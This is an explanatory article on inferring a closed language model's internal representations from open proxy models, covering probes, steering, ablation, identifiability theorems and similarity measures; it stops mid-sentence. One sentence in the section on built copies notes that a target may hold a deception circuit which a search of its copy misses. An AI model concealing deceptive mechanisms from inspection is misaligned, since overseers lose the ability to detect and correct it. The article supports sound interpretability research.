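# Using Proxy Models to Infer the Internal Representations of a Different Target Model

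## Why one model is studied in place of another

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Interpretability research tries to explain how the network computes those probabilities. Most of its methods need access to the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes for each input. With access to both, a researcher can record what happens inside the model on a given sentence, alter part of it, and see how the output changes.

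Nobody outside the company that built them can see the internal states of many widely used models. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no closed model whose provider releases them. Commercial interfaces return text and sometimes log-probabilities for a few likely tokens. The Claude and GPT-5 families return no log-probabilities, so Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) left them out of a comparison of eleven models in *Surrogate Fidelity*.

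The other obstacle is limited computing power. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the finest-grained methods can require more computing power than is practical for the largest models. Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, lacked the computing power to run 70-billion-parameter Llama models themselves, so they used hosted services, even though anyone may download the weights.

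Researchers often study the internals of one model to draw conclusions about another. The model they examine is the proxy (papers also call it the surrogate or the source), and the model they draw conclusions about is the target.

### Kinds of proxy

An open model from another family, with a different developer and different training data, is the proxy least related to the target. Chlenski and colleagues, for instance, used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to explain the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A smaller model from the target's own family is not necessarily a safer choice. In the same study, the smallest Qwen, with half a billion parameters, agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens.

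A proxy can also be a closer relative of the target, such as its base model, which is the network before its developers tune it to follow instructions, or a checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through training. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) covered several of these relations with 110 pairs of models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the pairs matched a base model with an instruction-tuned one. Few developers publish checkpoints, but they are available for the Pythia and OLMo families. Even a checkpoint can mislead, because a network's internal state sometimes changes abruptly when training merely continues on similar data. Michaelov and colleagues raise this point about new versions of closed models.

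Other proxies are copies that researchers build. A distilled copy is a smaller network trained to imitate the target's outputs. A simplified copy imitates the target's activations with parts that are easier to interpret. Building a simplified copy requires access to the target, so it helps when the target is hard to interpret but not when its internals are secret. Barez and colleagues warn that two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms, so a copy may contain mechanisms that the original lacks. They are more concerned that the original may have a circuit for deception even if a search of the copy finds none.

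The last kind of proxy is a reader, a separate model that processes text the target has already written. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) runs such text through small open models and uses their activations to flag invented content, including in text from GPT-4. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a similar detector, and *Sightline* (2026) uses an open model to process a closed model's recorded calls and trace how data flows through an application. A reader's activations are evidence about the text, and the method does not require the target to have had similar activations when it wrote that text. Singh and colleagues tested seven readers, which performed within 2.3 percentage points of each other even though the largest was eighteen times the size of the smallest. This suggests that much of the signal is in the text itself.

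### A worked example: the sentiment direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, a list of numbers that represents the input at that point. This vector has 896 entries in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2,048 in the 3-billion-parameter model of the same family.

The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. After layer $l$ the stream is

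$$h^{(l)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right),$$

where $h^{(0)}$ encodes the token itself, $a^{(k)}$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention heads, which move information between tokens, and $m^{(k)}$ is the output of a small network that transforms the information at each token separately.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of sentiment in this stream. They generated short film reviews from a template, some with words like "incredible" and "enjoyed" and others with "horrible" and "hated", and recorded the vector at the adjective. Subtracting the average negative vector from the average positive one gives a direction from negative to positive sentiment, $d = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$. They also derived directions by four other methods. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the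 cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with 0.02 or less between any of them and a random direction.

A linear probe uses such a direction to classify text as positive when the score $w^\top h$ is high enough. Tigges and colleagues took tokens with very high or very low scores from ordinary web text and compared the probe's classifications with labels from GPT-4. The two agreed 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method used to find the direction.

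Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha d$, to change what the model writes. When Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 an enthusiastic review and steered it in the negative direction, its continuations gradually turned hostile but stayed mostly coherent. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) later tested the same method on small Llama and Qwen models. Steering against a "good news" direction moved 70% to 84% of neutral prompts towards the negative.

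Ablation, by contrast, removes the representation's component along the direction. If $u$ is the direction scaled to length one, the representation $h$ becomes $h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$. Tigges and colleagues did this at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b, using a version of the direction that they had optimised for its effect on the output. On film reviews that the model had classified with 100% accuracy, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percent.

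All of this starts from a concept that the researcher picks in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, and approximates each representation as $h \approx Dz$, where nearly all entries of $z$ are zero. Each column is an SAE feature, and researchers work out afterwards what, if anything, it stands for. Sentiment may not appear as a single feature; Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction would split into several more specific ones.

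A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task, so it describes how a model computes, while directions and features describe what it represents. For the film reviews, Tigges and colleagues traced a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the last occurrence of the word "movie", and later heads read it from all three words to predict the next word. Replacing the circuit's activations at the adjective and verb with those from a review of opposite sentiment reversed 97% of the predictions. Replacing only the part along the sentiment direction reversed 58%, so the direction carries much, but not all, of the information the circuit uses.

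### Five claims of increasing strength

Suppose a researcher has found all this in a proxy. Any of five things might then be true of the target:

1. Same outputs: the target labels reviews as the proxy does.
2. Same information: one can decode sentiment from the target's representations too.
3. Same geometry: sentiment stands in the same relation to other concepts, in angles and distances.
4. Same use: the target relies on that information when it labels a review.
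5. Same steps: the target computes the label by the same sequence of operations.

Each claim needs its own evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) borrows a ladder from the theory of causality, in which the lowest rung is correlation and the next is the effect of an intervention. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Observation can settle the claims about outputs, information and geometry, but the claim about use needs an intervention such as ablation. The claim about steps needs further evidence, because an ablation that breaks a behaviour does not show that the researcher has found the only way the model can produce it.

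The claims are ordered by strength, but they do not form a strict chain of implication. Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where models converge on the same representations, from weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithms but encode them with different geometry. Using a proxy depends on inferring stronger claims from weaker ones, and every such inference can fail.

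Two models can give the same outputs without holding the same information. A positive-or-negative label is a single bit, and a model can hold much more than that about a review. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that information about usage, which includes tone, remains in the representations after the shared sentiment direction is removed. A target that tracked only polarity could still match such a proxy on every label. Chlenski and colleagues also found that when models agree on an answer, the parts of the prompt that drove it often differ between them. If the target is closed, its labels come from a product, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that a hidden system prompt, a filter or a web search may have shaped them, and that the provider can change any of these without notice.

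Information and geometry come apart for a mathematical reason. Let the representations of models A and B be related by $h_B = M h_A$, with $M$ any invertible matrix. Then every probe $w_A$ has an exact counterpart $w_B = (M^{-1})^\top w_A$, because

$$w_B^\top h_B = w_A^\top M^{-1} M h_A = w_A^\top h_A.$$

If a linear probe can decode something from A, another linear probe can decode it from B. But $M$ may stretch some axes and shrink others, which changes angles and relative distances. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve both.

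Real models show something like this. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, extracted directions for eight emotions from the two Qwen2.5 models mentioned above. Probes that saw only the eight emotion scores classified tweets with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger, so both models hold the information. Within each model, Khan and colleagues then compared the direction from negative to positive emotions with the direction from negative to positive film reviews. The angle between them was about 88 degrees in the smaller model and 77 in the larger. After they removed from the emotion directions a single component that dominates neutral text, the angles were 53 and 57 degrees. Whether the two models' geometries look alike therefore depends partly on how researchers prepare the data. Similarity scores such as CKA, which compare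 two models' representations of the same inputs, also involve such choices.

Two models with the same representational geometry may still use it differently. The layers below a given point determine the representation there, but how the model uses it depends on the layers above. For example, two models with identical lower layers and different upper layers would have the same sentiment direction in those lower layers, but only one of them might use it.

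Ablations by Khan and colleagues show how much the information a model holds can differ from the information it uses. In the larger Qwen, a probe on the cleaned-up emotion scores classified film reviews with 78% accuracy, but deleting that whole set of directions at the same layer lowered the model's own accuracy only from 91.0% to 90.7%. On tweets, the probe reached 90%, and the deletion lowered the model's accuracy by seven points. The model may never have relied on those directions for film reviews, or it may have the same information elsewhere. A probe on the full representation reached 91%, which fits the second explanation.

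Steering experiments show a similar pattern. In a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes, sentiment is easiest to probe in layers 8 to 11. According to *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), steering at layers 5 to 7 shifted the share of positive outputs by 74 percentage points, compared with 60 at layers 9 to 11. The effect at the later layers is still large, and the suggested reason for the gap is simply that a later change passes through fewer remaining layers.

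The direction matters as well as the layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions for sentiment and truthfulness in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The best direction for probing was never the best for steering at the layers they had chosen in advance, and the two differed in 59 of 60 cases across a wider sweep of layers. A good probe gives less weight to directions along which reviews of the same polarity vary widely. Steering worked better with directions closer to the simple difference between the class averages.

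Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b both use sentiment but route it differently. They studied GPT-2 small on film reviews, and Pythia-2.8b on short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and the model must predict how one of the two feels about an invitation. In the stories, the important attention heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and then passed the sentiment on to the repeated name near the end. Altering the commas alone changed the answer about as much as altering the words before them (37% against 38%). Because the tasks differed, the contrast in routing may be due as much to the stories as to the models.

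It is also somewhat unclear what "the same steps" should mean. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that attention heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so heads in different models can't be matched by number. Trott suggests comparing components by criteria such as what they do, how deep in the network they sit, when in training they appear and which other components they work with. These criteria can give different answers. Trott tracked heads that attend to the preceding token through the training of four sizes of Pythia, with nine random seeds for each. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after roughly a thousand training steps, but their position in the network varied considerably more.

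## What matching outputs imply about internal representations

When the target is closed, researchers can often compare only its outputs with the proxy's. If two models give identical probabilities for every possible next token, then under a mild condition their final-layer representations hold the same information. This is not guaranteed if the probabilities are only close, or for earlier layers even if they are identical.

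### Identical outputs and the last layer

A language model computes its probabilities by comparing its last representation of the text with one stored vector for each token. Write $f(x)$ for the last representation of text $x$, also called its embedding, and $g(y)$ for the stored vector of token $y$, its unembedding. The probability of $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)},$$

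so a token is more probable when its unembedding has a larger dot product with $f(x)$. This formula is a softmax. Many image classifiers use it too, with class labels in place of tokens, and most of the experiments on this question use such classifiers.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) contains the basic theorem. Suppose that models A and B share a vocabulary, both have $n$-dimensional embeddings, and their next-token probabilities match after every text. If B also meets a "diversity condition", there is an invertible matrix $M$ such that $f_B(x)=M f_A(x)$ for every text $x$.

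The diversity condition requires a model to use all $n$ dimensions. If we subtract the unembedding of a reference token $y_0$ from those of all other tokens, at least $n$ of the resulting vectors must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the rest. The same must hold for the embeddings, relative to some reference text. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider the condition easy to satisfy because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

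The proof is short. In the log-odds of any token $y_i$ against $y_0$, the denominators of the softmax cancel:

$$\log p(y_i\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)=f(x)^\top\left(g(y_i)-g(y_0)\right).$$

The two models have the same log-odds, so the right-hand side is the same for both. Take $n$ suitable tokens and make the differences $g(y_i)-g(y_0)$ the columns of a matrix $L$. Then $L_A^\top f_A(x)=L_B^\top f_B(x)$. Diversity makes $L_B$ invertible, which gives

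$$f_B(x)=(L_B^\top)^{-1}L_A^\top f_A(x),$$

and the product of the two matrices is $M$. It must be invertible, because otherwise B's embeddings could not fill all $n$ dimensions.

Any linear probe on one model's last layer therefore has an exact counterpart on the other's. The proof also shows that a perfect match on the log-odds of "positive" against "negative" establishes agreement on only one weighted sum of the entries of $f(x)$. To determine all 896 entries in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a researcher would need the log-probabilities of at least 897 tokens for each text, far more than commercial interfaces return.

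Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, studied what matching outputs imply when the diversity condition fails. If a model has three-dimensional embeddings and its unembedding differences all lie in one plane, the part of $f(x)$ perpendicular to that plane never affects the output. Another model with the same outputs could have a very different perpendicular part, or only two-dimensional embeddings. Marconato and colleagues proved that the parts of the two models' embeddings that do affect the outputs still match up to an invertible linear map, even if the embeddings have different numbers of dimensions.

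A linear property confined to the part of the representation that affects the outputs therefore holds either in all models with the same outputs or in none. For example, suppose a model reads a text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" If a linear probe on the embedding of the text alone can predict the probabilities of "yes" and "no", a similar probe exists for every model with the same outputs. Parallel directions may not carry over completely. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, then in another model with the same outputs, the two steps are only guaranteed to be parallel within the part that affects the outputs.

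### Nearly identical outputs

Independently trained models almost never produce exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p_A(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_A(y\mid x)}{p_B(y\mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the models agree exactly. Nielsen and colleagues proved that no value above zero, however small, guarantees similar embeddings.

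They did so by constructing pairs of models. In a simple version, four labels have unembeddings of equal length $\rho$, pointing east, north, west and south. Each input's embedding points closest to the unembedding of its own label. The second model swaps the unembeddings of the west and south labels and moves their inputs' embeddings with them, so that each embedding keeps its length and its angle to its own label's unembedding. The embeddings of inputs labelled "east" and "west" point in opposite directions in the first model but are at right angles in the second. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map can turn the first model's embeddings into the second's.

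As $\rho$ grows with the embeddings held fixed, both models become almost certain of the same label, and the KL divergence goes to zero. For an embedding of length one, a label whose cosine with the embedding is 0.5 below the best label's has $e^{-0.5\rho}$ times the best label's probability. This factor is 0.22 when $\rho=3$ and about 0.0001 when $\rho=18$. In a simulated pair built this way, Nielsen and colleagues found that the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as $\rho$ rose from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of representations is an invertible linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001.

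KL divergence weights each token's error by the token's probability, so disagreements about improbable tokens barely affect it. The theorem's proof, however, relies on log-odds for improbable tokens as much as for probable ones. In ordinary text only a few next tokens are plausible, so most of the log-odds that determine the embedding involve tokens that hardly affect the KL divergence.

Trained networks show similar rearrangements. Nielsen and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier, each with a two-dimensional last layer, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In all ten copies, "automobile" was next to "truck" and "cat" was next to "dog". But "airplane" was next to "bird" in only five, and in four others "frog" came between them. One pair of networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.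 However, the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, far from zero, so their outputs did not match closely. The pair is evidence that models with nearly equal losses can differ internally, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. The two-dimensional layer also forces the ten classes into a ring, a constraint that no language model has.

Nielsen and colleagues also devised a distance between output distributions that does give a guarantee. For each label $y$, let $s(y)$ be the standard deviation, across inputs, of its log-odds against a reference label. The main term of the distance is the largest value, over labels, of

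$$\mathrm{sd}_x\left[\frac{\log p_A(y\mid x)}{s_A(y)}-\frac{\log p_B(y\mid x)}{s_B(y)}\right],$$

and a second term does the same with inputs and labels exchanged. Improbable labels count as much as probable ones. In the simulated pair, this distance stayed near 1.32 while KL vanished. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of the embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2n\varepsilon$.

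The bound is only informative when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2n)$, which is 0.25 for a two-dimensional layer but less than 0.0006 for one with 896 entries. The two CIFAR-10 networks were 1.55 apart, above both limits. Even well outside the range where the bound applies, models with closer output distributions seem to have more similar embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane, with 20 random starts at each width from 16 to 256 units, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had closer output distributions by this measure, with less variation between runs, and their embeddings were more similar. Whether large language models converge in the same way has to be tested.

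In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, used a simpler distance. A model's logits are the dot products $f(x)^\top g(y)$, shifted so that they average zero over the labels. If $D^2$ is the mean squared distance between two models' logits, the mean canonical correlation of their embeddings is at least

$$1-\frac{D^2}{n\mu},$$

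where $\mu$ is the variance of one model's logits along the least variable of the $n$ directions they occupy. KL can stand in for $D^2$ only if neither model ever gives a label a probability below some $\tau$. In that case

$$D^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of KL is at least 23 million.

This is a problem for distilled copies, because the standard way to train one is to minimise its KL divergence from the original. In the 2026 experiments, Nielsen and colleagues trained some copies that way and others to match the original's logits. On an artificial task with seven classes, every kind of copy matched the original's 99.9% accuracy, but the mean canonical correlation with the original was 0.58 for the KL copies and 0.999 for the logit copies. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph,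 the correlations were 0.52 for the KL copies and about 0.77 for the logit copies, and their accuracies were 48% and 49% respectively.

The clearest result came from pictures of birds. The original network had learned to represent attributes such as crest colour in a form that a linear probe could decode. Probes on the KL copies did little better than guessing among the 33 attributes, even though those copies identified the birds more accurately than the logit copies did. Probes on the better logit copies came within 17 percentage points of probes on the original. In the bird and seven-class experiments, the logit copies were also closer to the original in KL, so some of the difference may reflect a closer match overall. Still, a researcher who failed to find crest colour in a KL copy would have been wrong to conclude that the original lacked it.

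### Hidden layers

Outputs constrain earlier layers even less, and a very simple network is enough to show why. Suppose it multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden representation and then by $W_2$ to get the output. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W_2W_1=(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1),$$

so a network with weights $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$ has the same outputs but a different hidden representation. For example, take

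$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second network then has the weights

$$AW_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both networks turn the input $(1,0)$ into $(2,0)$ and the input $(0,1)$ into $(1,1)$. In the first network, the hidden representations of these inputs are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, at right angles. In the second they are $(2,2)$ and $(1,2)$, only 18 degrees apart.

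The two hidden layers here at least hold the same information, because $A$ is invertible. With a wider hidden layer, they may not. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described all the weights that minimise the squared error of such a two-layer linear network on its training data. They distinguished four kinds of solution by what else the weights minimise. Here, "size" means the sum of squared entries.

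| Solution | What it minimises besides error | Hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden representations and of $W_2$ | Unique up to rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of $W_1$ and $W_2$ | Unique up to rotation and reflection |

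The general and least-squares solutions have this freedom because the hidden layer can carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as $W_2$ gives it zero weight or cancels it out. In a task about the positions of items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found an optimal solution whose hidden representations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The two minimum-norm solutions carry no irrelevant information, and the training data alone determine the angles and distances between their representations.

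Researchers often fit a linear regression from one network's hidden representations to another's and take a good fit as a sign that the networks process information similarly. This test is called linear predictivity. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among solutions of a given kind and then compared them. The fit depended mainly on the kind of solution, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. A least-squares network could predict the hidden layer of a network that computed a different function, because it kept so much of the input. A minimum-norm network predicted a least-squares network poorly even when both computed the same function, because it lacked the irrelevant information that the least-squares network kept. The same issue arises when researchers fit linear maps to transfer probes from a proxy to a target.

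The kind of solution a real network resembles therefore matters. Braun and colleagues found that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise favours the constrained solutions, but robustness to weight noise does, and it selects the minimum-representation-norm solutions. They suggest that training methods that favour small weights could be one reason separate networks end up with similar representations.

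Most networks apply a nonlinear function between $W_1$ and $W_2$, so an arbitrary $A$ no longer leaves the output unchanged. One can still change the representation without changing the output by reordering neurons, duplicating them, or adding new ones that don't affect the next layer. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. This took deliberate optimisation, whereas ordinary training from small initial weights had produced a representation that followed the structure of the task.

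### From similar representations to similar function

It is safer to infer similar outputs from similar representations than the reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines usable information as how much a representation improves the predictions of a given type of predictor, such as a linear one. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the answer beyond what the other provides. They are representationally similar if neither adds usable information about the input as a whole. The correct answer is a function of the input, so two representations that hold the same information about the input also hold the same information about the answer. The reverse does not follow, because two networks can both keep the information a task requires but discard different parts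 of the rest.

Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, they fitted a map from one layer to the other, then ran the rest of the second network on the mapped representation. When the map reconstructed the second layer almost perfectly, the second network nearly always retained over 95% of its normal accuracy, but it often retained that much even when the reconstruction was poor. In many pairs, the map worked well in one direction and badly in the other, so a good fit from proxy to target does not imply a good fit from target to proxy.

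Agreement on a detailed task was stronger evidence of similar representations than agreement on a coarse one. Almudévar and Ortega compared pairs of layers on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and on 20 broader classes that group them, and found that the pairs almost always looked at least as similar on the broad classes as on the fine ones. They tested no transformers and compared only networks of the same general type.

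Braun and colleagues conclude that networks with the same representation can have different functions. This only appears to contradict the safer direction, because the two papers define "function" differently. Almudévar and Ortega mean what a suitable predictor could extract from a layer, while Braun and colleagues mean what the network actually outputs. Two networks with identical hidden layers and different $W_2$ are functionally similar only in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, so the inference does not extend to how the target uses its information.

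### Where language models depart from the theory

Large models trained on similar text may not match each other's outputs. They would match if they all approached the true distribution of that text, but Marconato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they do. A model with a fixed number of dimensions may be unable to represent the true distribution, and a softmax gives every sequence some probability, even though many sequences never occur in real text. Developers also train their models on different data and use instruction tuning to move a model's outputs away from those of its base model.

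Vocabulary is another obstacle, because all these results compare probabilities for the same set of tokens, and models from different families usually divide text into tokens differently. Marconato and colleagues suspect that a version of their theorem holds for the tokens two vocabularies share, but they have not proved it. A base model and its instruction-tuned version normally have the same vocabulary and width, so they come closest to meeting the formal requirements. A smaller model from the target's family often has the same vocabulary but a different width, so the original theorem does not apply, leaving only the weaker one for unequal dimensions.

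The biggest gap is in the intermediate layers, where researchers do most of their probing and steering. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending these results to those layers as an open problem.

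## How similarity between representations is measured

Theory gives no guarantee about intermediate layers, but anyone with two models' activations can compare those layers by computing a similarity score. Outsiders can't do this for a closed target, so any claim about how similar its representations are to a proxy's is extrapolated from pairs of open models. Even for open models, different measures can lead to opposite conclusions, and some give high scores to models that have nothing in common.

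### Comparing distances between inputs

Like attention heads, neurons in different models can't be matched by number, and the two models' representations may have different lengths. Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they compared computational models with brain recordings, because they did not know which unit of the model should match which neuron or patch of tissue. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a method that avoids matching units at all. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has four steps:

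1. Give both systems the same $n$ inputs and record their representations.
2. Within each system, compute how dissimilar the representations of every two inputs are. A common choice is one minus their correlation, which is 0 for perfectly correlated representations and 2 for perfectly opposed ones. Euclidean distance is another.
3. Put these numbers in an $n\times n$ matrix for each system. The matrix is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so only the $n(n-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal matter.
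4. Correlate those entries between the two matrices, usually with Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that the matrix captures which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so it can be used to compare very different systems. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential study of the inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects, which used brain scans from humans and recordings of single neurons from monkeys.

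Suppose two models represent four film reviews, one for each combination of positive or negative sentiment and formal or casual style. Model A represents each review with two numbers, $\pm3$ for sentiment and $\pm1$ for formality, while model B uses $\pm1$ for sentiment and $\pm3$ for formality. The Euclidean distances between the reviews are then as follows.

| The two reviews differ in | Number of pairs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
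|---|---|---|---|
| Formality only | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Sentiment only | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

In each model, reviews that differ in both respects are furthest apart, but the order of the other distances differs between the models. Spearman's correlation between the two lists of six distances is 0.5.

### Three other measures

Let $X$ be a matrix in which each row is model A's representation of one input, and let $Y$ be the same for model B. We first subtract the mean of each column, so that shifting all of a model's representations by the same vector doesn't change the measured similarity.

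Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare networks and showed how it relates to RSA. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two models' representations of input $i$, the numerator equals

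$$\sum_{i,j}(x_i^\top x_j)(y_i^\top y_j).$$

CKA is therefore high when pairs of inputs with large dot products in one model also have large dot products in the other. For the four reviews, the diagonal entries are 36 and 4 in $X^\top X$, 4 and 36 in $Y^\top Y$, and 12 and 12 in $Y^\top X$. All other entries are zero, so CKA is $288/1312\approx0.22$.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for one direction in each model such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

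$$\rho_i=\max_{u_i,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xu_i,\,Yv_i).$$

The mean of the $\rho_i$ is the mean canonical correlation that Nielsen and colleagues used for last layers. It is exactly 1 for the four reviews, because dividing A's first number by 3 and multiplying its second by 3 gives B's representation.

The last measure uses only nearest neighbours. Let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in model A, and $N_Y(i)$ the $k$ closest in model B. The mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

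$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k=1$, each review's nearest neighbour in A has the same sentiment, while in B it has the same formality. The score is 0.

| Measure | Changes that do not affect it | Score for the four reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Shifts and any invertible linear map | 1 |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling, and anything else that keeps distances in the same order | 0.5 |
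| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | 0.22 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Anything that keeps each input's set of nearest neighbours | 0 |

(RSA with correlation as its dissimilarity is not quite unaffected by rotation, because rotating a vector changes the average of its entries, which correlation subtracts.)

All four scores are correct, but they measure different properties. The CCA score reflects that both models hold the same information. The CKA score is low because the models' geometry differs, with the most prominent distinction in A being the least prominent one in B.

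Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should not ignore such differences in scale. Networks trained from different random starting weights tend to develop similar principal components, the directions along which representations vary most. Scale also affects training, since gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, at least in linear models. CCA can't distinguish two networks that match only in their highest-variance directions from two that match only in their lowest-variance ones.

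CCA also fails completely when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. An invertible linear map can then generally turn any set of representations into any other, and Kornblith and colleagues proved that every measure unaffected by such maps gives all full-rank representations the same score. Comparing two 4,096-dimensional layers on 1,000 sentences would therefore yield perfect canonical correlations whatever the models were. The variant SVCCA avoids much of this problem by first discarding low-variance components, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance.

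### Why wide layers look similar by chance

CKA still distinguishes representations when a layer is wider than the number of inputs, but its score for unrelated models is then far from zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show why. Suppose that two models each have $d$ dimensions, that all dimensions are independent with variance 1, and that the two models' representations have nothing to do with each other. Divide $Y^\top X$ by $n-1$ to get the covariances between the two models' dimensions. Each covariance has a true value of zero, but its estimate from $n$ inputs has a variance of $1/(n-1)$. CKA adds up the squares of all $d^2$ estimates, and squares can't cancel out, so the numerator is on average

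$$\frac{d^2}{n-1}.$$

The denominator contains the covariances within each model. Its $d$ diagonal entries are close to 1, and the squares of its off-diagonal entries add up to roughly $d^2/(n-1)$, for the same reason as before. The denominator is therefore about $d+d^2/(n-1)$, and the expected score is roughly

$$\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d+d^2/(n-1)}=\frac{d}{n-1+d}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,025 inputs, the chance score is $4096/5120=0.8$. A researcher who did not know the formula might well take 0.8 as strong evidence that two models represent text similarly. Lowering the chance score to 0.05 at this width would require nearly 78,000 inputs.

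Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance score. If the models are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in B is equally likely to be any of the other $n-1$ inputs, so it is also one of the $k$ neighbours in A with probability $k/(n-1)$. For $k=10$ and 1,025 inputs, that is about 0.01 at any width.

Width also distorts CKA when the models really are related. Suppose that half of the variance in each model comes from a signal they share. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,025 inputs, the same calculation gives

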